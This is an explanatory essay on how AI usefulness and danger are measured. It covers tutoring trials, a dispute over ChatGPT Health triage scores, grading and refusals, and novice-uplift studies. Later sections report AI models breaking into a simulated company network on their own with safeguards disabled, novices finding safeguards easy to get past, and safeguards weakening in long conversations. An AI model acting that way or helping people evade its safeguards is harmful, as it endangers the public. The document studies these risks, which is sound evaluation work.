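Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured both task success and later unaided performance. Their experiment involved nearly a thousand students aged roughly 14 to 17 at a high school in Turkey, in about fifty classrooms according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Teachers first reviewed a mathematics lesson with the whole class. The students then solved practice problems with their notes and textbook, and the researchers randomly assigned each classroom to one of three conditions:

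- GPT Base, a chat window similar to ChatGPT
- GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with instructions that drew on teachers' advice and were meant to protect learning
- no AI

Afterwards, everyone took an exam without AI, notes or textbook.

| Condition | Practice grade compared with no AI | Exam grade compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Harm largely gone |

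These are relative changes. If students without AI had averaged 40 out of 100 in both practice and the exam (an invented figure), the GPT Base students would have scored about 59 in practice and 33 in the exam. The GPT Tutor students would have scored about 91 in practice but close to 40 in the exam.

The practice grades alone would have suggested that both chatbots were a great success. Bastani and colleagues attribute the loss to students using GPT Base as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, so asking them whether the chatbot helped would also have given the wrong answer.

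The result is less precise than a thousand students might suggest, because students in the same classroom share a teacher and tend to get similar results. With n students in classrooms of m, and a correlation of ρ between classmates' scores, the sample is worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independently assigned students. For 1,000 students in classrooms of 20 and an invented ρ of 0.1, that is about 345. It is still a large experiment, but it covers one school, one subject and a model from 2023.

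Bastani and colleagues argue that an exam without AI is relevant even if these students will have AI for the rest of their lives, because models make mistakes and people have to be able to check them. That is a good reason to care about unaided skill, but the experiment did not test whether students with AI catch its mistakes. A further test could let students keep the chatbot, give them problems it gets wrong, and count how often they notice. Students who had practised without AI might do better on that test, or they might be too inexperienced with the chatbot to doubt it.

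### Trials in which AI tutoring helped

Several later trials had better results. The largest, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), covered 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to design the AI tools they thought would best help their own students. Scores rose on supervised, in-person exams, but students' course activity and satisfaction did not change. Course evaluations would therefore not have shown this benefit, just as the Turkish students' opinions did not show the harm.

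*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a smaller trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils on a mathematics website chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Expert tutors read every message LearnLM drafted and revised it until they were happy to send it. Pupils in the LearnLM group did at least as well as the others on every measure of learning.

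The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages unchanged or after changing only one or two characters. This is a rather demanding measure of teaching quality, because the tutors were deciding what a real pupil would see. But it applies to single messages. If each message had the same independent chance of approval, only about 7% of ten-message conversations would need no real correction (0.764¹⁰). Some of the tutors' changes were surely matters of taste, so LearnLM might teach just as well unsupervised, but no pupil in the trial used it that way.

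OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* reports a test of the company's own "study mode" for ChatGPT. Students with access to it scored roughly 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than a group without AI. In neuroscience, the company could not distinguish the results of students with study mode from those of students using ordinary online resources. Technical problems reduced the time some students spent in study mode, which may have hidden a benefit.

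*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an older experiment, with 274 people, that involved no conversation. Learners received mathematics hints that ChatGPT or human tutors had written. Those with ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. The difference between ChatGPT's hints and the tutors' was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two are equivalent. Because these learners did not have to decide what to ask, the result is not evidence about the prompting problems that the programming students had.

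The guidance built into these systems probably explains part of their better results, but only Bastani and colleagues isolated its effect, by giving similar students the same model with and without teaching instructions. In their trial, guidance mostly prevented harm and did not produce a clear gain. The other trials also differ in the students' ages, the subject, the model and the comparison group. The trial with British pupils, for instance, compared supervised LearnLM with a human tutor, so it doesn't show how much either adds to studying alone.

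The paper on the 19-university trial attributes its success to letting instructors design the tools, and contrasts this with evidence that students do worse with generic chatbots or centrally designed tools. But LearnLM was centrally designed and did well, at least under supervision, while GPT Tutor had teachers' input and produced roughly no net gain or loss. Close supervision and a good fit with the course could both matter, but none of these trials varied them separately.

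A more capable model does not seem to be the main difference. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, even though ChatGPT-4 does better on reasoning benchmarks. It attributes this to course exercises rarely needing the extra ability. Comparing separate studies could easily miss a modest effect, and both versions are now old.

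The harm has persisted with newer tools. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, "Faster Completion, Less Learning," as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that produces learning.

### Simulated students

Trials like these take months, so developers also test AI tutors on simulated students, each with a misunderstanding such as adding the denominators when adding fractions. The tutor talks to the student, and then experts or another model mark the transcript. They might check whether the tutor found the mistake, asked about the student's reasoning and avoided giving away the answer.

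A score of this kind measures teaching quality as the markers define it. Adding a quiz at the end wouldn't measure learning, because the model playing the pupil could already add fractions before the lesson. It may answer correctly only because the conversation could plausibly end with the pupil understanding. Simulated students also tend to be too polite and forthcoming, as simulated customers do, and a bored teenager is probably harder to imitate than a customer returning a product.

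No published study appears to rank several AI tutors by their scores with simulated students and then check whether real students learn more from the higher-ranked ones. The LearnLM trial recorded both expert approval and pupils' results, but it tested only one AI tutor, so it could not show whether better-rated teaching leads to more learning.

Such a study would have to be large. If two competent tutors differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers need about 1,570 students per tutor for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they assign whole classrooms. They can still use simulated students to detect a tutor that gives away the answer in its first message, since that check doesn't require anyone to learn.

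## Checking whether the test itself creates or hides the drop

The way testers ask for and mark answers can also raise or lower a score. A dispute over ChatGPT Health, a feature OpenAI added to ChatGPT in January 2026, shows how hard it can be to tell these effects from real failures.

### The 51.6% figure

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the product sent people to the right level of care, starting two days after its launch. Clinicians wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. The researchers ran each of the 60 versions in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender and sometimes added a friend's reassurance or an obstacle to getting care.

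The prompts used the first person, but with headings such as "About me" and "My situation". ChatGPT Health had to write a short explanation, state its confidence and choose one letter:

- A: monitoring at home
- B: a doctor's appointment within a few weeks
- C: a doctor's appointment within 24–48 hours
- D: the emergency room immediately

The prompt told the model to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. Three doctors set the correct letters using clinical guidelines, and half the vignettes had two acceptable letters.

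When D was the only correct answer, ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). Those 64 responses came from just four vignettes, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without test results. The asthma vignettes accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

The 16 variants of a vignette tended to get the same answer, so they added little information. The four vignettes produced 13, 15, 5 and 0 errors, which implies a correlation of about 0.62 between responses to the same vignette. By the formula used earlier for pupils in the same classroom, the sample is worth about

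64 / (1 + 15 × 0.62) ≈ 6

independent responses. One of the journal's reviewers made a similar objection. The reviewers' concerns also led Ramaswamy and colleagues to test four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right, though OpenAI may have updated it in the meantime. The error rate therefore depends heavily on which emergencies one counts.

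| Emergencies counted | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma and ketoacidosis (the published figure) | 33 of 64 | 51.6% |
| Those two and the four textbook emergencies | 33 of 192 | 17.2% |
| Ketoacidosis alone | 5 of 32 | 15.6% |
| Ketoacidosis and the four textbook emergencies | 5 of 160 | 3.1% |

These rates don't estimate how often ChatGPT Health fails its users, because the cases aren't a sample of the emergencies that users bring to it. The results do show that it did badly on one asthma case and was unreliable on ketoacidosis when it had the test results.

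The test also had no untrained participants. It measured the model alone on curated input, so it cannot show an interaction gap. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but two of the journal's reviewers had also doubted that the prompts resembled what real patients would write.

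### A replication that changed its own conclusion

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much the exam-style prompt contributed to the errors. Its co-authors include Enrico Coiera, the critic of Babylon's test. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in the researchers' region, so they tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google directly.

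In their first study, five models received the same patient-style messages about 17 new cases. They scored 63.6% under the exam-style rules and 70.1% when they could answer freely, a difference of 6.4 points before rounding. The researchers then took one asthma case and changed only the answer format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

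An earlier version of the paper, based on this study alone, attributed triage failures to the evaluation format, "not model capability". The asthma experiment is good evidence that format can matter enormously on a single case. But the researchers removed the answer format, the other exam-style rules and the model's standing instructions all at once, so any of these could account for the 6.4-point difference. Both conditions also used the same messages, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of lay wording.

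The second study avoided most of these problems. It gave six models the original 60 cases and varied the wording and the answer format separately. The researchers had a language model rewrite each case as a patient might tell it, while keeping all the facts. A doctor compared the rewrites with the originals and found that 8 of the 60 changed the content or the apparent urgency, for example by adding that the patient had no lab results. The researchers replaced those eight before running the test.

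| | Model chooses a letter | Model answers in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

A tester who ran only the original prompt and the patient's wording in free text would see a drop of 3.1 points and might blame the lay wording. The other two cells give two ways of dividing up that drop:

wording first, then format: +2.6 − 5.7 = −3.1

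format first, then wording: −1.2 − 1.9 = −3.1

Patients' wording raised the score when the models answered multiple-choice questions and lowered it when they wrote free-text answers. The effect differed by 4.5 points between the two formats, so it can't be summarized in a single number.

These differences are small. With 60 cases, each case is worth 1.7 points, so even the 5.7-point difference is fewer than four cases. The main statistical tests also did not account for all six models answering the same cases, which probably made the results look more certain than they were. The study therefore supports the idea that lay wording alone need not lower a score, but it is weak evidence that lay wording raises one.

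The four cells also differ in their answer instructions, which the table doesn't show. The original prompt asks for an explanation and a confidence rating, while the patient's version with a letter forbids any explanation. A cleaner design would use the same answer instructions with both wordings.

The effect of format also varies by model. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, ran the same design on three much smaller models, using the rewrites from before the doctor corrected them. With the patient's wording, answering in free text instead of by letter raised one model's accuracy by 16.7 points and lowered the others' by 10.0 and 6.7, though the 6.7-point drop could easily be chance. The researchers could detect whether a case was an emergency from the models' internal activity about equally well in both formats. This suggests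 that format affects how a model selects its answer more than how it reads the case.

### Grading conditional advice

Free-text answers need a grader, which adds another possible cause of a drop. On the four emergency vignettes, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues found these rates of under-triage, which means recommending too low a level of care:

| | Model chooses a letter | Model answers in free text |
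|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | 20.8% | 50.0% |

Much of the increase came from ketoacidosis cases without test results. When the models had to choose a letter, they chose D every time. In free text, they typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two AI judges converted the replies to letters. They were instructed to grade the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, so they often graded this advice as C.

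The judges also gave different grades to the same replies. When the models answered the original wording of this case in free text, one judge gave a D to one of the six replies and the other gave a D to five. The under-triage rate was therefore 83% by the first judge's grades and 17% by the second's.

But the free-text errors may be more than a grading problem. A patient who follows the whole plan will get to hospital if the readings are high, but one who stops at "be seen today" may book an afternoon appointment instead. Graders agreeing on a letter wouldn't show which of these a patient would do. A better test would show the reply to untrained readers and ask what they would do next.

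By a rough keyword count, 60% of the free-text replies made their advice conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient. A test that ends after one reply cannot show what the model would have advised with the answers. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance so that the model can ask questions before giving its final recommendation.

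Their design still can't fully separate the effects of grading and format, because the models produced new replies in each condition. A tester could instead let a model answer in prose, then ask it to choose the letter that matches the advice it just gave. If its letter differs from the grader's, the grading is at least partly responsible. The check is imperfect because the second request may make the model reconsider.

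Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) checked the grader more carefully in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. Two people independently coded 240 free-text recommendations. They agreed with the AI judge 81.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (82.6%). The chatbots scored higher in free text (58.9%) than with letters (53.2%), the opposite of the six-model study's result for the patient's wording. However, the free-text instructions also left out the definitions of the four levels and any mention of psychiatric triage, so the answer format may not explain the difference.

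Refusals raise a similar problem. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, ran the original benchmark on OpenEvidence, a platform built for doctors. It under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies. It also declined to choose a letter in 31 of the 480 responses that had a single correct answer. Its accuracy was 71.3% without those 31 and would be about 66.7% if they counted as wrong, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's 66.2%. All its refusals came in less urgent cases without test results, where asking for more information may well be sensible. It is better to report refusals separately than to give either percentage alone.

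### How the original authors answered

Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the replication, but they had already answered many of the same objections during peer review. They acknowledged using a single prompt template without testing alternatives. They defended forcing the model to answer with a letter, saying this made results reproducible and left less room for subjective grading, but accepted that it might suppress the hedged advice a model would otherwise give.

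The disagreement between the replication's judges strengthens the case for using letters. ChatGPT Health's explanations also generally matched its letters. In the asthma case, it noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended prompt medical attention instead of emergency care. This is evidence against the idea that the required format forced it to choose C when it would otherwise have chosen D, although the format could have influenced the explanation too.

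Their argument that the result was probably a lower bound on real-world errors is less convincing. They reasoned that the vignettes were complete and well organised, so performance with incomplete consumer inputs was "unlikely to be superior". The replication shows that patients' wording doesn't always make performance worse, but the rewrites in its second study kept every fact. In its first study, when answers had to be a letter, accuracy was 68.0% for structured cases and 61.2% for short patient messages that left out measurements. The difference could be due to chance or to a change in the standing instructions, but it is consistent with their prediction about missing facts.

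The replication doesn't refute the 51.6% figure for ChatGPT Health either. It tested other models on only one variant of each case, the one with a white man and no added reassurance or obstacle. ChatGPT Health made one error on that variant of the four emergencies, so the replication's results should be compared with 25% rather than 51.6%. According to the original study's log, ChatGPT Health was also running on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than most of those in the replication, so the other models may have done better because they were more capable. Testing ChatGPT Health with both wordings and both answer formats would be much more informative.

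### When experts dispute the answer

The three doctors who set the original answers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 (the maximum is 1). But the doctor who checked the replication disagreed that the asthma cases had to be classed as emergencies. If C also counted as correct for those cases, the published error rate would fall from 33 of 64 (51.6%) to 5 of 64 (7.8%).

That doctor co-authored the replication, so the judgment is not independent. The full asthma case includes low oxygen and other worrying measurements, which make D easier to defend. The symptoms-only version omits those measurements but still accepts only D as correct. An answer key can therefore be right for one version of a case and doubtful for another, as with the rewritten tenancy question.

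Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to rate their 112 psychiatric cases. Two clinicians who rated the same case agreed 63.1% of the time on average, so a clinician graded against another's answers would score only about 63%. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in a similar order but drew the lines between levels in different places, and 97.1% of their errors were too cautious. A score based only on exact matches can't distinguish a chatbot that confuses mild cases with severe ones from one that is consistently more cautious than the answer key.

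### Participants who guess or paste

Tests with people have further problems because some participants choose an answer almost at random to finish quickly, while others paste the written case into the chatbot and copy its answer. The figures below are invented and assume four answer options.

| | Model-alone | Person-alone | Assisted | Interaction gap | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tries and writes their own messages | 90% | 45% | 65% | 25 points | 20 points |
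| 15% of people in both groups guess | 90% | 42% | 59% | 31 points | 17 points |
| 30% of people with the model paste the case and submit its answer | 90% | 45% | 72.5% | 17.5 points | 27.5 points |

Guessing makes the gap look larger and the uplift smaller, so the model seems less useful on both measures. Pasting does the reverse. If a study has both problems, they may partly cancel out and produce a plausible result.

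Paying participants for correct answers should reduce guessing. Testers can also use attention checks, but they should give them before assigning people to groups and set the exclusion rule in advance. Otherwise, they could discard the people who struggled most, as SymptomAI's filter may have done.

Pasting is sometimes realistic, as it was for the person with the lawyer's email. Testers can let participants paste the documents a real user would have, but present the rest of the case as a video or recording. They can also compare participants' messages with the case text and report results with and without the messages that closely copy it.

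Role-play can make the drop look larger or smaller than it is, including in the medical trials that used invented cases. As a partial check, researchers can have some participants ask about a real problem they have already resolved, and compare how often they and the role-players leave out important facts. Hindsight may make the real accounts clearer, though.

### What to state when reporting a gap

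Readers need the following information to judge whether an interaction gap is real:

- how many different cases the result rests on, with the score for each and a margin of error that allows for repeated use of the same cases
- the exact input for the model-alone score, what the participants saw, and any facts that differed
- the answer format in each condition, with separate tests of wording and format if both changed
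- who graded the free-text answers, how often graders disagreed, and how they treated conditional advice and refusals
- who set the correct answers, how often independent experts agreed with them, and the result without disputed cases
- how the researchers recruited and paid participants, whether participants could paste, and how many dropped out or were excluded
- the model or product, its version and settings, and the dates of the test

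## What the gap means for claims that a model is dangerous or safe

Even a carefully measured interaction gap is better evidence about a model's usefulness than about its danger. If untrained people get poor results from a model, that counts against a company's claim that the model is useful to them, but it gives much less support to a claim that nobody could use the model to cause a disaster.

### Typical users and the most capable ones

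The argument about usefulness has two premises:

1. A claim that a model is useful to the public concerns what typical users achieve with it.
2. Typical users often achieve less with a model than the model achieves alone on curated input.

If both premises are true, the model-alone score tends to overstate how useful the model is. The second has exceptions, such as the people with the flight manual who did better than their assistant, so testers have to check it for each product.

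The argument about danger has three premises:

1. A claim that a model can't help anyone cause serious harm covers every plausible user, including the most capable.
2. A small number of successes could be enough to cause serious harm.
3. Skilled and persistent users get results from a model that novices don't.

Poor results with novices don't show that a model is safe. A company can avoid this problem by claiming only that beginners can't misuse its model, because beginners are then the right people to test.

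The second premise is the reason that average results are such a poor guide here. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people attempt something harmful and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding at a harmful task, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If a model doubles each person's chance to 0.2%, this rises to 86%. That increase of 0.1 percentage points would be almost useless in a product for patients. It would also be nearly impossible to detect, because a trial with 77 people in each group would have about a 79% chance of recording no successes in either group.

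The third premise needs a qualification. The most skilled users may get the best results with a model and still gain little from it, because they could have managed without it. In the reanalysis of ChatBench, people with less ability gained more. The largest increase in danger may therefore come from people who know enough to use a model's answers but not enough to work alone, and a test with only complete beginners would miss them.

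If novices succeed at a task with a model and similar people fail without it, the claim that the model is safe is false for that task, and testers don't need to recruit anyone more skilled. A high score when the model is tested alone is weaker evidence of danger, because someone who can't judge the answers may not be able to use them.

Testers check claims about the most capable users through capability elicitation, which means trying to get more out of the model. This differs from fact-finding, in which the model prompts the user for more information. Better fact-finding does little for an expert who already supplies every relevant fact, but it can help a beginner a great deal.

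Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, testers carry out elicitation with the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best supporting software available. OpenAI still regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because somebody may later find a better method. Thorough elicitation therefore can't prove that a model is safe, but a weak result from it is much better evidence of safety than a weak result from novices.

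### Two studies of novices in biology

Biology has produced the most direct evidence on novices, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or for a weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks in a real laboratory, in 39 sessions of four hours each.

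The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models, then received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out what to do and what to ask. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

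The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have had no effect or even made success less likely.

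The second study found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several leading models and others only the internet. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This is an increase by a factor of about three and a half, and the paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio.

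Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone, and the models often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%, an interaction gap of 24 points. On a test about human pathogens, both scored about 41%. Novices beat the best model alone, 28% to 21%, on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions, but that result comes from only 18 questions, and a few participants had found questions from this test online.

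Novices using models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, who could take 90 minutes or more per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. Only ten people, none with a science background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and the other 47 did the programming tasks. Some participants had evaluated language models before, so they may have been better at using them than most beginners.

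The two studies used models of about the same age, so stronger models don't explain the difference in results. In the computer study, experts supplied the test problems and had already chosen the relevant facts, as in ChatBench. People in the laboratory had to write their own questions and then do the work by hand. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that text conveys some of the necessary skills poorly. Model errors also contributed to the difference, since on one task the models often gave wrong answers that a beginner would struggle to spot.

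Hong and colleagues describe their result as a gap between benchmarks and real-world usefulness. Their trial measured only uplift for novices. It didn't measure an interaction gap as defined earlier, because a language model can't carry out laboratory work by itself and therefore has no model-alone score on the same tasks.

### What a null result shows

How reassuring a null result (no clear difference between the groups) is depends first on the study's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people to succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer people succeeded in both groups, so the trial had much less power than intended.

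They calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, those odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17%. The trial was therefore more likely to miss a near-doubling of the success rate than to detect it. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 400 people per group, by the formula given earlier for medical trials.

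The result still makes a jump to 40% very unlikely under these conditions. The 95% interval for the main outcome extends up to 2.62 times the rate without models, or about 17%, whereas the specialists and forecasters surveyed beforehand had predicted 27% on average.

More time might have changed the result. Participants with models got further through the tasks, and some might have finished in another month, or they might have stalled at the later steps, where models seemed to help least. In the computer study, people with models kept improving during most of the tasks while the scores of people without them stayed largely flat, so a shorter test would have found less uplift.

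The models in a study also go out of date while the researchers write it up. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives a rough idea of the pace. It reports estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI measures cybersecurity tasks by how long a human expert would take, then finds the longest ones that models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded the trend.

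At that rate, the length would more than double between the end of the trial and its publication, and increase almost tenfold by December 2026. Models may well be improving more slowly at laboratory work than at hacking, so we can't assume the figure holds for biology. But a null result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about whether current models help novices, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating theirs as a worst-case estimate.

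A safety claim can also become outdated because of other companies' models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. In cybersecurity tests in 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models, and a later test found a smaller gap. If a company's model is safe only because of its safeguards, the protection may last less than a year before somebody can download a similarly capable model.

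Anyone reporting a null result should give the dates of the models, the time allowed and the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. The study is worth repeating when a new model working alone does clearly better on related tests, or when a new product takes over a step that people used to have to do themselves.

### Whether clumsiness is a protection

Users' lack of skill may itself limit the harm a model can do. Most people who might misuse a model are not experts, and if they fail to use much of what it offers, the danger is smaller than benchmarks suggest. The two biology studies give this some support. Novices with models often did much worse than models alone, and in the laboratory they had trouble turning good advice into finished work.

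But this protection mainly stops people who were unlikely to succeed anyway. It does much less to stop someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

The gap may narrow as people gain practice. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Most had tried to verify the models' answers, and about half had expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. People who learn when to accept a model's answer could close part of the gap without learning more biology.

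The laboratory trial is evidence in the other direction. People who used the models more did no better on the one task with enough successes to analyse. Between the second and eighth weeks, the group with models also came to think the models helped less. Practice may help little when the hard part is manual work, so the gap may not close by itself in every case.

Developers are also working to close the gap. A model that asks about the skipped insulin is better for the patient, but the same skill could help a would-be attacker who doesn't know which facts matter. Developers therefore need safeguards that recognise dangerous requests, including vague ones. Keeping models bad at asking questions would be a poor way to prevent misuse, because it would make them less useful to everyone else.

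Agents weaken the protection most because they need little from the user. In the earlier worked example, the person had to mention a fact, understand the answer and follow it. An agent that finds the facts and acts on them itself skips those steps. For the same reason, the telecom agents did better when they could operate the phone themselves than when they had to guide a customer.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the clearest case so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest AISI has built, and its designers did not deliberately leave any way to break in. The two OpenAI models took control of the target systems without human help in every completed run, which the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the first model to complete AISI's small and weakly defended network succeeded in only 3 of its 10 attempts.

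*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models received an objective "and nothing else". A person who supplied only that objective would have had almost no opportunity to make mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had disabled the models' cybersecurity safeguards.
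- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack.
- Some standard Windows protections were off, and the software lacked the most recent security updates.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models easier access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

Experts had also prepared everything before the models began. A novice would have to obtain a capable model without working safeguards, connect it to suitable software and find a way to reach the target. AISI tested what the models can do alone and did not measure uplift, which is how much they would help a human attacker. Zorz also reports that AISI thinks a person steering the agent, or a larger budget, could improve the results.

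Even with these conditions, the test is strong evidence against relying on users' lack of skill as a safeguard in cybersecurity. A study of novices typing questions into a chat window would have missed the ability AISI found. The barrier is still higher in biology, because somebody has to do the physical work. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* names access to laboratories and sensitive materials as an obstacle, though not an absolute one.

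### Ordinary safety on untidy prompts

Most safety claims concern everyday behaviour, such as warning people about a danger or refusing a harmful request. Testers often measure this with single, clearly written prompts. Ordinary users write vaguely, misspell words and sometimes talk to a chatbot for hours, so a model that behaves well in the tests may not behave well with them.

Informal wording alone may matter least. In the triage replication, rewriting cases in patients' words while keeping every fact changed average scores by only a few points, some up and some down. But that experiment measured medical judgment, so it is only indirect evidence about warnings and refusals.

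Missing facts are a more serious problem. Suppose someone asks which product will remove a stain from a bathroom floor, and mentions three messages later that they have already poured bleach on it. A model that would warn about mixing chemicals if the first message included both facts might recommend a dangerous product in its first reply. Missing context can also make a model refuse a harmless question, so a test should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

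Long conversations give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it behaves well in 99.5% of its replies and mistakes are independent, the share of 50-reply conversations with at least one mistake is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 22%

Real mistakes probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make that share smaller. But the error rate could also rise as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Accuracy fell in a similar way in the experiments with split instructions, because models relied on their own earlier mistakes.

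Zhang and colleagues, who studied longer use, report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. The figure comes from a language model's reading of what participants wrote about their experience, so it doesn't measure how often the safeguards failed. People who met few refusals had little reason to mention them. The questions were also exam-style, and many may have looked like ordinary science to the models. The result is still a reason to doubt that these safeguards would have stopped a persistent beginner.

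Detecting rare failures requires very large tests. If testers see no failures in n independent conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A perfect record in 1,000 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a product with a million daily conversations. Where one failure could be fatal, as with a missed emergency, testers should not only estimate the average failure rate but also search for the conversations most likely to go wrong.

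A test of whether a product behaves well has to use the version the public gets, with its safeguards on. Testers of dangerous capabilities, such as AISI, usually turn the safeguards off. A company therefore needs separate evidence for the claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability and the claim that its product behaves well.

### What developers and regulators ask for

Leading developers define some of their danger thresholds by what novices could do with a model's help. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's High threshold applies when a model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create a known threat. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

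Most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they fit these definitions fairly well. The ten people who answered the written questions in the computer study fit them less well, because their backgrounds were in subjects such as English and film.

Both companies also have thresholds that concern more capable people. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's second threshold concerns a well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A trial with undergraduates can't show that a model is below either threshold.

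The frameworks measure help against an old baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for well-resourced teams assumes access only to the best AI models of 2023. This keeps a gradual increase from going unnoticed. If each of five successive models added 3 points of uplift over the one before, a company that compared each model only with its predecessor would measure 3 points each time and miss the total of 15.

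Neither framework specifies how much uplift is too much. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold doesn't make clear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the laboratory trial, about 5% of participants with access to models completed the central tasks, which could be alarming or reassuring depending on which share the threshold requires. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in great detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

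OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken precautions without waiting for a large trial. In 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology because it might meaningfully help novices, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Finding no effect in a study that small doesn't justify removing a precaution, although finding a large effect can justify adding one.

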